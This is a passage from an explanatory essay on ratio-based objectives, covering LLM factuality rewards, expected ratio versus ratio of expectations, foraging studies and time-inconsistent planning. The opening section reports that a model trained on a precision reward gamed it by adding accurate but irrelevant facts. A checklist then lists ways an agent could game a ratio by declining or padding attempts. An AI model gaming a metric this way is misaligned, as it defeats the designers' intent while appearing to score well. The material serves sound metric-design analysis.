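As far as the benchmarks report, nobody trained the models compared above to maximize these ratios. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on precision directly, using reinforcement learning on prompts that call for long factual answers. An automatic checker, VeriScore, split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence supporting them. If F of the T claims were supported, the reward for precision was F/(T + 1).

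They also tested two additions to this reward, a detail bonus and a relevance bonus. The detail bonus grew with the logarithm of the number of supported claims. The model received the relevance bonus if a language model judged its answer better than one from the original model. The results below are averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

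| Reward used in training | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, small bonus for detail | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, large bonus for detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

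With precision as the only reward, the numerator grew from 23.5 to 30.0 and the denominator shrank from 45.6 to 40.1. The judge still rated the answers lower, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues attribute to facts that had little to do with the question. Adding the bonus for detail made the problem worse. When they asked a model in an early experiment who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

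Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also report that rewarding factuality alone led to much shorter and less detailed answers. In the table, however, the number of supported claims went up in the precision-only run. The 1 they added to the denominator to avoid division by zero may have helped, because with it one correct claim earns only 0.5, while fifty correct claims earn 0.98. Detail fell more clearly in their preparatory training, in which the model learned to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers. Precision rose to 55.9 percent, but supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

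The study is good evidence that a model can raise its precision by becoming less relevant, but weaker evidence that it will do so by saying less. The study has no human evaluation, and the fact checker and the judges are all language models.

Recall is harder to reward than precision in long answers, because nobody has a complete list of the relevant facts. *FActScore* (2023), which measured precision by splitting long answers into single facts, left recall to future work. A common substitute for recall divides the number of correct facts by a constant K. *FactCorrector* (2026) sets K to the median number of facts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reject this approach because it is semi-arbitrary and can give a recall above 1. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts before training and rewards the model for covering them as well as for being truthful.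 The model cannot shorten this list during training, but it gets no credit for covering facts that the list omits.

For short answers, recent work rewards declining directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" can reduce wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and declining r, then answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above r. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts r for each question, using an estimate, made before training, of how often the model gets that question right. The estimate has a lower limit, for example 0.05, to keep the model from declining hard questions too early. During training, the method also subtracts from r a penalty that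 changes from batch to batch, which is meant to calibrate the model's confidence and keep the updates stable. In both papers the score is a sum over a fixed set of questions, so the model can't raise it by shrinking a denominator.

### A checklist for a proposed ratio

1. List what every action adds to N and to D, including declining, waiting and stopping early. An action that adds nothing to D lets the agent wait for perfect opportunities at no cost.
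2. Calculate the score of an agent that never tries, one that makes only its safest attempt, and one that adds a thousand trivial attempts. If any of them beats the behavior you want, change the counts or add a guard.
3. Write down what happens when D is zero, and check that the software does the same when it averages over runs.
4. Find the chance of success at which one more attempt starts to raise the score. Compare it with the chance at which you would want the agent to try, given what a failure costs.
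5. Imagine an improvement you would welcome, such as a right answer where the agent used to decline, and make sure that it cannot lower the score.
6. Ask who controls the number of tasks offered. If the agent can influence which tasks arrive or which ones the record includes, a denominator of "all tasks" is not fixed.

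## Choosing between the expected ratio and the ratio of expectations

After deciding what to count, the designer must choose how to average over runs. The expected ratio, E[N/D], is the average of the runs' ratios, while the ratio of expectations, E[N]/E[D], averages N and D separately and then divides. If one run has 1 success in 1 attempt and another has 50 in 100, the expected ratio is (1.0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and the ratio of expectations is 51/101, or about 0.505.

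The results differ because the two methods give the runs different weights. N equals D · (N/D), so

E[N]/E[D] = E[(D/E[D]) · (N/D)].

The ratio of expectations is therefore also an average of the runs' ratios, but it weights each run by its denominator, so the run with 100 attempts counts 100 times as much as the run with one attempt. In the expected ratio, both runs count equally.

These weights can reverse a decision, as they do for the job-seeking agent from the first section. Suppose each run is a single cycle, which consists of an hour's search plus any job the agent accepts. The two types of job are equally likely.

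| Policy | Job found | Pay N | Hours D | N/D | Weight in E[N/D] | Weight in E[N]/E[D] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | Type 1 | 10 | 5 | 2.00 | 1/2 | 5/9 |
| Accept both | Type 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 1/2 | 4/9 |
| Accept type 1 only | Type 1 | 10 | 5 | 2.00 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Accept type 1 only | Type 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

With equal weights, accepting both jobs scores ½ · 2 + ½ · 0.75 = 1.375, and accepting only type 1 scores ½ · 2 + ½ · 0 = 1.0. The weights in the last column give the hourly incomes from the first section, 1.444 for accepting both and 1.667 for accepting only type 1, so accepting only type 1 is better. When the agent declines a job, the cycle ends after one hour with no pay. If the agent accepts only type 1, these cycles have a weight of ½ in the expected ratio but only 1/6 in the ratio of expectations, because they take up one hour out of every six.

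Welsh, Peterson and Altmann (1988), in *The Fallacy of Averages*, give the exact difference between the two averages:

E[N/D] = E[N]/E[D] − cov(N/D, D)/E[D].

The covariance, cov(N/D, D), is positive if runs with large denominators tend to have high ratios, and negative if they tend to have low ones. For the agent that accepts only type 1 jobs, the covariance is 2 and the mean denominator is 3 hours, so the expected ratio is 1.667 − 0.667 = 1.0. For the agent that accepts both types, the correction is only 0.069, because its cycles vary little in length.

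The correction can also go the other way. Using old measurements of rats, Welsh and colleagues find that the skeleton makes up 6.51 percent of body mass if we average the rats' percentages, but 5.83 percent if we divide mean skeleton mass by mean body mass. The second figure is lower because it gives more weight to the heavier rats, whose skeletons were light relative to their body mass.

### When the two averages agree

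The formula shows that the two averages are equal whenever the ratio and the denominator are uncorrelated. This is the case if D is constant, or if outside events set the number of attempts and every attempt has the same chance of success. If good weather allows 100 attempts and bad weather 10, and 70 percent of attempts succeed on average in either case, both averages are 0.7. But an agent that can stop a run while its ratio is high creates a correlation even when it is only tossing a fair coin, as a later section explains.

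The averages also come together if each run contains many cycles and we compute one ratio for the whole run. Let K be the number of cycles in a run. For K = 2, the agent finds two type 1 jobs with probability ¼, one job of each type with probability ½, and two type 2 jobs with probability ¼. The expected ratios are:

- Accept both: ¼ · 20/10 + ½ · 13/9 + ¼ · 6/8 = 1.410
- Accept type 1 only: ¼ · 20/10 + ½ · 10/6 + ¼ · 0/2 = 1.333

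Accepting both is still better, but by much less than over one cycle. For K = 3, the order changes:

- Accept both: ⅛ · 30/15 + ⅜ · 23/14 + ⅜ · 16/13 + ⅛ · 9/12 = 1.421
- Accept type 1 only: ⅛ · 30/15 + ⅜ · 20/11 + ⅜ · 10/7 + ⅛ · 0/3 = 1.468

| Cycles in each run, K | Accept both | Accept type 1 only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.375 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.410 | 1.333 |
| 3 | 1.421 | 1.468 |
| 10 | 1.438 | 1.624 |
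| No limit | 1.444 | 1.667 |

The selective agent gains more from pooling because it earns nothing only if every job in the run is type 2. The probability of that falls from ½ to ¼ to ⅛ as K goes from 1 to 3.

By the law of large numbers, each policy's expected ratio approaches E[N]/E[D] as K grows, and for large K the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K.

Adding more runs does not have the same effect as making each run longer. Suppose an evaluator tests both policies on a million runs of two cycles each, computes the pay per hour of each run and averages the results. The averages will be very close to 1.410 and 1.333, which puts the policies in the wrong order for long-run income. To estimate long-run income from short tests, the evaluator should divide each policy's total pay across all runs by its total hours.

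The expected ratio and the ratio of expectations can still differ in endless runs if chance can send different runs into permanently different conditions. Suppose a machine settles at the start into one of two modes, with equal probability. In the fast mode, it makes 9 attempts an hour and a third of them succeed. In the slow mode, it makes 1 attempt an hour and always succeeds. However long the runs are, the expected ratio is (1/3 + 1)/2 = 0.667, and the ratio of expectations is (3 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.4. In a unichain process, every run has the same long-run ratio, so the gap disappears as runs get longer.

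The table compares only policies that follow the same rule in every cycle. For K = 2, an agent that tracks its earnings can do better than both. It should decline type 2 jobs unless it is in the last cycle and has earned nothing so far, which gives an expected ratio of 1.483.

### The case for each average

The ratio of expectations suits repeated runs that share one budget of time or attempts, because time saved on one run can go to another. Ecologists call this the principle of lost opportunity. Bateson and Kacelnik (1996), in *Rate currencies and the foraging starling*, describe it as comparing the gains from each choice with the gains from spending the same time on an alternative. Maximizing E[N]/E[D] takes into account what the time spent on one run could have earned in others. Under the expected ratio, a run that earns nothing scores zero whether it takes one hour or fifty, so the agent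 has no reason to stop early when a run is sure to fail.

The expected ratio suits runs that belong to different people. Suppose 100 workers each go through one cycle and then compare their hourly pay. If they accept both types of job, about 50 of them earn 2.00 an hour and 50 earn 0.75. If they decline type 2 jobs, 50 earn 2.00 and 50 earn nothing. The average of the individual hourly rates is higher under the first rule. The group's total pay divided by its total hours is higher under the second (500 for 300 hours, compared with 650 for 450), but the workers who decline type 2 jobs cannot use the hours they save to look for another job.

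Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, recommend judging each outcome separately when the decision-maker will carry out a policy only once. In one of their examples, a town must choose between a gas plant and battery storage to back up its solar farms. It will build only one facility, so it cannot count on good and bad outcomes averaging out.

Even for a single run, the expected ratio is the right objective only if something depends on that run's ratio, such as a bonus proportional to a salesperson's success rate. A worker on the last job of a career might instead value each hour of free time at 1.50. A type 2 job pays 3 and uses up free time worth 4.50, so the worker should decline it. This worker's goal is N − 1.5D, which is an ordinary sum.

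### The same choice in machine learning

Multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent collects several kinds of reward, has its own names for the two averages. The designer provides a utility function u that turns the totals into one score. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) defines scalarized expected returns as the utility of the average totals, and expected scalarized returns as the utility of each run's totals, averaged over runs. If u is N divided by D, the first is the ratio of expectations and the second is the expected ratio. If u is a weighted sum, the two criteria always agree.

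Mertens and colleagues associate scalarized expected returns with repeated operations, such as those of a company that processes many videos and cares about its average power use, throughput and delay. They associate expected scalarized returns with a patient who will undergo a treatment once.

The choice also depends on how long a period counts as one run. Hayes and colleagues describe a power plant that must limit its pollution. They recommend scalarized expected returns if the law caps emissions over a whole year, because days of low emissions can then offset days of high emissions. They recommend expected scalarized returns if the plant pays a fine for every day over a limit.

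Other nonlinear utilities can also reverse a choice, depending on whether the average is taken before or after applying the utility. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, the utility is the sum of the squares of two totals. The first lottery gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability, and the second gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. The utility of the average totals is 18 for the first lottery and 12.02 for the second. The average utility is 19 for the first and 19.4 for the second, because the rare outcome (10, 2) has a utility of 104.

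*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh et al., 2026) combines both criteria in one formula, G(E[F(R)]). F transforms each run's totals R, and G transforms the average of the results. An F that leaves the totals unchanged gives scalarized expected returns, and a linear G gives expected scalarized returns. One F it suggests, for measuring efficiency, divides a power of one total by a power of another. If both powers are ½, this is the square root of N/D. The square root ranks individual runs in the same order as N/D, but it can rank policies differently after averaging because it gives less weight to very high ratios.

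In a small example by Kim and colleagues, the utility is the sum of the logarithms of two totals, so it increases with their product. Two actions each give a product of 9, and a third gives 16. Choosing randomly between the first two raises the product of the average totals to 25, although each run still gives 9. The random mixture is best under scalarized expected returns, while the third action is best under expected scalarized returns. A ratio of expectations never requires this kind of mixture. If two policies have ratios of 0.6 and 0.8, choosing between them by a coin toss at the start gives a ratio between those two values.

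Mertens and colleagues also describe a third criterion, which applies the utility at every step and adds up the results. For a ratio, this gives the mistaken per-step reward n/d from the second section. It makes more sense for immediate harms, such as a single high dose of a toxic substance.

Sometimes more than one criterion matters. Mertens and colleagues mention a company that wants a low average time per order but loses its reputation if a few customers wait very long. They illustrate the problem with a simulated workplace in which three employees share three toxic tasks over 30-day periods. Optimizing the average utility of each month's doses kept all three employees near the monthly limit, while optimizing the utility of the average doses protected the two more experienced employees and exposed the third more. They used a different learning algorithm for each criterion and only three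 random seeds, and present the result as a proof of concept.

In classifier evaluation, this is the choice between micro- and macro-averaging. Micro-averaged precision divides the total number of right answers across all groups by the total number of answers. Macro-averaged precision is the average of the groups' individual precisions. The groups are usually the categories that a classifier assigns, but they can also be documents or customers.

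Suppose a system gives one customer 900 answers, of which 855 are right, and another customer 100 answers, of which 50 are right. Its micro-averaged precision is 905/1,000 = 0.905, and its macro-averaged precision is (0.95 + 0.50)/2 = 0.725. Correcting ten wrong answers raises the micro-average by 0.01 whichever customer received them. It raises the macro-average by 0.05 if the customer with 100 answers received them, but by only about 0.006 if the other customer did. A designer who optimizes the macro-average should therefore expect the system to improve most for customers with few answers. The macro-average also needs a rule for customers who received no answers, while the micro-average is undefined only if nobody received any.

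### The fallacy of the averages

Biologists argued about the same two averages in the early 1980s. Models of foraging usually assume that an animal maximizes its expected energy gain divided by its expected foraging time, E[G]/E[T]. In 1981, Templeton and Lawlor accused several papers of a "fallacy of the averages". They argued that these papers described fitness as the average of energy per unit of time, E[G/T], but calculated E[G]/E[T], according to *Revisiting the “fallacy of averages” in ecology* (Broom, Cressman and Křivan, 2019).

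In 1982, Turelli, Gillespie and Schoener replied that Templeton and Lawlor had misinterpreted the papers. Gilliam, Green and Pearson also replied that year, showing that the two expressions are equal in the foraging model that Templeton and Lawlor had criticized if the probabilities are chosen correctly. According to Bateson and Kacelnik, critics also objected that maximizing the average of the ratios has no obvious link to fitness, because it violates the principle of lost opportunity. Welsh and colleagues later concluded that Templeton and Lawlor may have picked unsuitable examples, but that their general warning was valid, since the average of a ratio usually differs from the ratio of the averages.

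Broom and colleagues explain the disagreement with an example from Stephens and Krebs. An animal can spend 8 minutes in one patch and get 5 units of food, or spend 3 minutes in an empty patch and then 5 minutes in another patch where it gets 6 units. Both plans take 8 minutes, so the second is better by one unit of food.

The first plan earns 5/8 = 0.625 units per minute, and the second earns 0.75, its total food divided by its total time. Averaging the second plan's rates over its two patches gives (0 + 6/5)/2 = 0.6, which makes it look worse than the first. This average gives the empty patch half the weight, although the animal spends only 3/8 of its time there. If we pick a random minute instead of a random patch, the average rate is 3/8 · 0 + 5/8 · 6/5 = 0.75, which matches the plan's actual rate.

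In general, if an activity makes up a share eᵢ of all events and each event takes time τᵢ, it makes up a share

tᵢ = eᵢτᵢ / Σⱼ eⱼτⱼ

of the total time. These are the same weights that turn an expected ratio into a ratio of expectations. Broom and colleagues conclude that expected gain per unit of time does equal expected gain divided by expected time, provided the first expectation is an average over time rather than over events. "Average gain per minute" is therefore ambiguous until we know which of the two it averages over.

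### What starlings maximize

Bateson and Kacelnik tested which average best describes animals' choices. Six starlings chose between two colored keys that each delivered five units of food. After a bird pecked the standard key, it waited either 2.5 or 60.5 seconds for food, with equal probability, for a mean of 31.5 seconds. The other key had a single delay that changed in response to the bird's choices.

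Each block began with eight trials in which only one key worked, four for each key, so that the bird could learn the current delays. The bird then made two free choices. The adjusting delay became one second shorter if the bird chose the standard key both times, and one second longer if it chose the adjusting key both times. The delay should therefore settle at the point where the bird values the two keys equally. As a check, the researchers first gave the standard key a fixed delay of 20 seconds, and the adjusting delay averaged 21.77 seconds.

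The two averages predict very different settling points, and the prediction for the expected ratio also depends on which parts of a trial count as time. Besides the delay, each trial included about a second before the first peck, 5 seconds of food delivery and a 40-second wait before the next trial.

| Time included in the ratio | Ratio of expectations | Expected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trial | 31.5 s | 20.65 s |
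| Delay and feeding | 31.5 s | 8.46 s |
| Delay only | 31.5 s | 4.80 s |

The ratio of expectations always predicts 31.5 seconds because both keys give the same amount of food and differ only in their mean delays. For the expected ratio with delay only, the standard key is worth ½ · (5/2.5 + 5/60.5) = 1.04 units per second, with most of that value coming from the short delay. This is equivalent to receiving 5 units after 4.80 seconds.

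The adjusting delay settled at an average of 5.61 seconds, which differed significantly from every prediction except 4.80 seconds. When the researchers held the delay constant at each bird's average, the birds chose the standard key between 42 and 58 percent of the time. At 5.61 seconds, the adjusting key delivered about 50 percent more food per unit of total trial time than the standard key, so birds maximizing long-run intake should have clearly preferred the adjusting key.

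In another version, the researchers kept the delay of the adjusting key at 20 seconds and changed the amount of food. Four of the six birds kept choosing the standard key however much food the adjusting key offered, so the amount never settled. The expected ratio, calculated using only the delay, predicted that the amount would settle at about 21 units, which Bateson and Kacelnik suggest was more than the birds could eat at once.

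They therefore ran a third experiment with smaller amounts. The standard key gave two units after 5 or 20 seconds, and the adjusting amount settled at 4.25 units. The expected ratio predicted 5.00 units if only the delay was counted, and 4.64 if feeding time was included. The ratio of expectations predicted 3.20 units or less.

Bateson and Kacelnik conclude that the starlings behaved as if they were maximizing the expected ratio and that they ignored some of the time in each trial. Both results conflict with the principle of lost opportunity. The evidence against the ratio of expectations is strong for these six birds, since 5.61 is far from 31.5. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, because a test with only six birds can easily miss a small difference from 4.80. The researchers also chose one very short and one very long delay to make the predictions as different as possible.

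Other animals show a similar pattern. Kacelnik and Bateson (1996) reviewed 59 studies in *Risky Theories* and found that animals consistently prefer variable delays to fixed ones. They suggest that associative learning could explain this, because food that arrives soon after a choice strengthens that choice more than food that arrives later. It could also explain why the wait after feeding has so little effect. Maximizing the expected ratio would then be a by-product of how animals learn, and Bateson and Kacelnik see no obvious advantage in it.

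They do suggest that it may do animals little harm in the wild, where very short waits for food may be rare. To show how much short waits matter, they made up random gains and times for 12 food items and calculated the average rate in several ways. Dividing the total gain by the total time gives 0.90. Averaging the rates of the 12 items gives 3.29, and more than half of that comes from one item that took only 0.30 time units. Pooling the items in pairs first lowers the average to 1.22.

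### Questions that settle the choice

- What is one run? Decide over what period someone will judge the result, such as a day, a year or a single customer's visit. Pooling several of these periods can change which policy is best, as it did between two and three cycles in the job example.
- If one run takes longer, does that leave less time for the others? If so, the runs share a budget, and the ratio of expectations accounts for what the agent could do with the time elsewhere.
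- Does each run belong to someone who gains nothing from the other runs? If so, and if that person cares about the ratio itself, use the expected ratio.
- How would you score one run with 1 success in 1 attempt and another with 50 in 100? If 0.75 seems right, you want the expected ratio. If 0.505 seems right, you want the ratio of expectations.
- Can the agent end a run early? With the expected ratio, it can then gain by stopping after a lucky start. Fixing the number of attempts per run removes this incentive.
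- How small can the denominator get? A few runs with tiny denominators can dominate an expected ratio, so look at the individual ratios before relying on their average.
- Do both averages matter? If so, optimize one and set a minimum for the other. A support service could maximize the share of all requests it resolves while keeping the average of its customers' individual rates above 0.8.

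## Why step-by-step planning fails on a ratio, and when plans stop being consistent

Dynamic programming is the standard way to find a policy that maximizes cumulative reward. It replaces one decision about a whole plan with many decisions about single steps. *A Theory of Time Inconsistent Optimal Control* (Björk and Murgoci, 2008) describes it as embedding the original problem in a family of problems, one for each time and state. The planner solves the latest problems first and uses their solutions to solve the earlier ones.

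Let V(s) be the largest expected reward the agent can still collect from state s. Then

V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. van Hasselt and colleagues credit Richard Bellman with noticing that expected cumulative rewards have this recursive form. The equation rests on Bellman's principle of optimality. Whatever the first action is and wherever it leads, the rest of an optimal plan must itself be an optimal plan from the state the agent has reached.

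The principle requires that the best continuation not depend on what the agent has already collected. A sum meets this requirement. If the agent has collected C and will collect F from now on, its total is C + F, so the continuation with the largest expected F is best for every C. The planner can therefore ignore C and store one value and one best action for each state.

Applying a nonlinear function u to the total usually breaks this. Hayes and colleagues point out that the largest E[u(C + F)] does not in general equal u(C) plus the largest E[u(F)], which invalidates the Bellman equation. Planning could still work if the ranking of continuations stayed the same, as it does with u(x) = eˣ, where C only multiplies the value of every continuation by the same factor. With a ratio, the ranking can change. Ma, Liu and Xia (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, start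 from the observation that dynamic programming does not work for ratio objectives. It fails for different reasons on the expected ratio and on the ratio of expectations, and letting the agent remember its counts fixes only one of these failures.

### The expected ratio: the best action depends on the counts

Suppose the objective is the expected ratio of successes to attempts, and the agent may make one last attempt, which succeeds with probability 0.6. If it has 1 success in 1 attempt, declining keeps its ratio at 1.0. Trying gives 2/2 with probability 0.6 and 1/2 with probability 0.4, an average of 0.8, so it should decline. If it has 0 successes in 1 attempt, declining keeps its ratio at 0 and trying gives an average of 0.6 · 1/2 = 0.3, so it should try. The state of the world and the difficulty of the attempt are the same in both cases.

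A planner that stores one action per state has to act the same way whether the earlier attempt succeeded or failed. If that attempt succeeded half of the time, always declining gives an expected ratio of 0.5, always trying gives 0.55, and randomizing between them gives a value in between. An agent that declines after a success and tries after a failure gets ½ · 1.0 + ½ · 0.3 = 0.65.

*Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same dependence on the past with investment bankers before the 2008 crash. The bankers kept their base salaries whatever they lost, but their bonuses depended on their returns. A banker who had already lost money could earn a bonus only by taking larger and larger risks to win the money back. To predict or plan such behavior, we need to know both the state of the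 market and the banker's returns so far.

Remembering the counts is enough to repair the expected ratio. N/D is a single function of the whole run, so we can split its expected value by the situation h in which the agent makes its decision:

E[N/D] = Σ P(h) · E[N/D | h].

Here h includes the counts so far. Changing what the agent does in one situation changes only that situation's term in the sum, so the action that contributes most to the total, as judged at the start, is still the best one when the agent reaches that situation. The expected ratio is therefore time-consistent, meaning that a plan judged best at the start is still judged best later. A later section shows how to build a planner that includes the counts in the state.

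### The ratio of expectations: the best action depends on what might have happened

Suppose each run begins with a chance event. With probability ½, the run pays 4 and takes 1 hour. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a quick job, which pays 1 and takes 1 hour, and a slow job, which pays 3 and takes 2 hours. We can judge this choice from the start of the run or after the chance event, when the agent knows it has missed the payment of 4.

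| Objective and time of judgment | Quick job | Slow job |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of expectations, at the start | 5/2 = 2.50 | 7/3 = 2.33 |
| Ratio of expectations, on arrival | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Expected ratio, at the start | 2.50 | 2.75 |
| Expected ratio, on arrival | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The slow job has the higher expected ratio both at the start and on arrival. Measured by the ratio of expectations, the quick job is better at the start but the slow job is better on arrival, so an agent that recalculates on arrival will abandon its plan.

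The slow job pays 2 more than the quick job and takes 1 hour longer, so choosing it instead raises an average below 2 per hour and lowers an average above 2. At the start, the average includes the lucky runs and is 2.50, so the extra hour lowers it. On arrival, the average no longer includes the lucky runs and is 1.00, so the extra hour raises it.

Remembering the counts does not help, because the agent has collected nothing and spent no time when it makes its choice. An agent that had definitely earned 4 in its first hour before choosing between the same two jobs would finish with a ratio of 5/2 for the quick job or 7/3 for the slow job, as in the first row of the table. That agent's record would include the 4, whereas the agent in the original example only had a chance of earning it.

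But the missed payment still affects which plan is best at the start. If the lucky runs paid x instead of 4, the quick job would give a ratio of (x + 1)/2 and the slow job (x + 3)/3. The quick job is better when x is above 3 and the slow job when x is below 3. So the agent's best choice after an unlucky start depends on how much it would have earned after a lucky one.

This makes sense if many runs share a budget of time. With 3,000 hours, an agent that takes the quick job can complete about 3,000 runs and earn about 7,500, while one that takes the slow job can complete only about 2,000 runs and earn about 7,000. The hour saved by the quick job gives the agent another chance at a lucky run. The calculation on arrival leaves this out because it includes no use of the agent's time other than the current job.

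### Independence and betweenness

Economists studied this kind of reversal while looking for alternatives to expected utility, the theory that people choose between lotteries by the average utility of the outcomes. The coin tosses in the second section showed that the ratio of expectations violates the theory's central axiom, independence. *Behavior under risk* (Epstein, 1992) states independence alongside a weaker axiom called betweenness. Let F, G and H be lotteries and α a probability.

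- Independence: if F and G are equally good, then getting F with probability α and H otherwise is as good as getting G with probability α and H otherwise.
- Betweenness: if F and G are equally good, then getting F with probability α and G otherwise is as good as either of them.

Betweenness is the special case of independence in which H is the same lottery as G. In *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, Dekel (1986) adds that if F is strictly better than G, any mixture that gives both a positive probability must be worse than F and better than G.

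The ratio of expectations still satisfies betweenness. For any two lotteries with positive denominators, the ratio of the mixture,

(αE[N₁] + (1 − α)E[N₂]) / (αE[D₁] + (1 − α)E[D₂]),

is a weighted average of the two original ratios.

Chew (1983), in *A Generalization of the Quasilinear Mean*, introduced a family of averages that includes this one, now known as weighted utility. Each outcome x has a utility v(x) and a positive weight w(x), and the value of a lottery is

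E[w(x)v(x)] / E[w(x)].

Let x be the pair of totals from a run, v be N/D, and w be D. The numerator then becomes E[N] and the denominator E[D]. Chew's outcomes were amounts of money or incomes, but the formula is the same. Chew and Epstein (1989), in *A Unifying Approach to Axiomatic Non-expected Utility Theories*, note that weighted utility reduces to expected utility if w is constant. For a ratio, a constant w means that D is the same on every run, in which case a sum of rewards is enough.

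One of Chew's aims was to explain the Allais paradox, which has the same structure as the choice between the quick and slow jobs. In Chew and Epstein's presentation, there are 100 equally likely states. Option A pays 1 million francs in states 1 to 11. Option B pays nothing in state 1 and 5 million in states 2 to 11. In the remaining 89 states, both options pay the same amount. Under independence, that shared amount cannot affect the choice, but people typically choose A if it is 1 million and B if it is zero. In the job example, the pay from a lucky run likewise doesn't depend on which job the agent would take after an unlucky start, but changing that pay changes the agent's choice.

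The difference between the axioms is visible in a triangle whose corners are three possible outcomes and whose interior points are lotteries over them. Under both expected utility and betweenness, lotteries of equal value lie on straight lines, but only expected utility requires those lines to be parallel. For a ratio, the lotteries with value c satisfy E[N] − cE[D] = 0, which is a straight line whose slope depends on c. Extended beyond the triangle, these lines all meet where E[N] and E[D] would both be zero. For the three outcomes in the job example, (4, 1), (1, 1) and (3, 2), this happens at "probabilities" of 1/3, 5/3 and −1. Chew and Epstein describe the same fan of lines for weighted utility in general.

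Betweenness also rules out one kind of reversal. Dekel, citing earlier work by Green, links consistent choice over time to the condition that a mixture is never better than both of its parts. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) gives a well-known example of preferences that break this condition. A mother has one treat for two children and would rather toss a coin than give it to either child. If she judged the situation afresh after the toss, she would want to toss again. An agent with a ratio objective never has this problem, because tossing a coin between two policies cannot beat choosing the better one. *Fairness, ambiguity and dynamic consistency* (Bradley and Stefansson, 2025) revisits the continuing debate over such cases for people who care about fair chances.

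### What a consistent agent has to give up

The example of the two jobs is an instance of a general conflict. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) restates a theorem by Hammond about agents who make decisions as uncertainty resolves in stages. Suppose an agent always follows the plan that its initial ranking of lotteries puts first, and its choice at a final decision depends only on the options there. Hammond called this second property consequentialism. If the ranking is also continuous and always ranks a better chance of better outcomes higher, the agent must be maximizing an expected utility.

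An agent that maximizes a ratio of expectations therefore has to give up one of the two properties. If it takes the slow job on arrival, it satisfies consequentialism but breaks its plan. If it takes the quick job, it keeps to its plan but violates consequentialism, because it would take the slow job if offered the same two jobs on their own.

Machina argued for giving up consequentialism. As Gul and Lantto report his argument, consequentialism applies over time the same separability that people with such preferences reject, so assuming it begs the question against them. A person who has faced a risk that did not materialize has still borne it, and may reasonably take it into account. For a ratio over many runs, there is also a more practical reason to take the lucky branch into account, since other runs will still land in it.

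Betweenness keeps step-by-step planning possible even without consequentialism, because it prevents every decision from depending on every other. Gul and Lantto prove that, for agents that follow their initial ranking, betweenness is equivalent to each of several conditions, one of which they call dynamic programming solvability. Their example is a choice of how to get to work. Suppose two plans are both optimal: drive if it rains and bike if it is sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. Then driving if it rains and walking if it is sunny must also be optimal, so the planner can choose for rain and for sun separately.

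Another equivalent condition is that, in each decision problem, the agent acts as if it were maximizing an expected utility, though the utility function may differ from one problem to the next. For a ratio, we can find this function directly. Let λ* be the best ratio available at the start. No plan has a higher ratio, so every plan satisfies

E[N] − λ*E[D] ≤ 0,

and only the best plans reach zero. A plan that maximizes the ratio therefore also maximizes the expected value of N − λ*D, which is an ordinary sum with a reward of n − λ*d at each step.

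In the job example, λ* is 2.50. The quick job scores 1 − 2.5 · 1 = −1.5 and the slow job scores 3 − 2.5 · 2 = −2.0, so the agent prefers the quick job both at the start and on arrival. Epstein gives the general version of this result for preferences that satisfy betweenness. He stresses that the utility function usually changes with the set of options, so these preferences still differ from expected utility.

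### Four ways to respond to a reversal

We can compare the possible responses by adding an earlier decision to the example. At the start, the agent can either enter the run described above or take a routine job that pays 12 for 5 hours, a ratio of 2.40.

| Response | What the agent does | Ratio of expectations, judged at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the initial plan | Enters the run and takes the quick job if unlucky | 2.50 |
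| Re-plan at every decision | Enters the run intending to take the quick job, then takes the slow one if unlucky | 2.33 |
| Seek an equilibrium among later selves | Foresees the switch and takes the routine job | 2.40 |
| Hold the initial price at 2.50 | Enters the run and takes the quick job if unlucky | 2.50 |

Ballestrero, in a master's thesis on the subject, calls the first three approaches pre-commitment, naive and sophisticated.

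Committing to a fixed plan gives the highest ratio by the designer's chosen measure. This is easy to arrange for software running a fixed policy, but harder for a person or a firm. A worker who arrives to find the slow job paying 1.50 an hour and the quick one paying 1.00 has a reason to switch, and may do so unless something prevents it. A fixed plan also doesn't account for events the designer left out of the model.

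**Re-planning** means making the best choice from each moment on. This is reasonable if the record really does start again, as it might for a new manager whose performance counts only from the day of arrival. Otherwise it can lower the overall ratio. Suppose the agent has signed up for the quick job in advance and can pay 0.50 to switch. On arrival, the slow job earns 2.5 in 2 hours even after that payment, or 1.25 an hour, so the agent switches. Its ratio, as judged at the start, is then 3.25/1.5 = 2.17, which is lower than if it had chosen the slow job from the beginning. Gul and Lantto note that critics of preferences without independence have long warned that people with such preferences would end up "making book against themselves".

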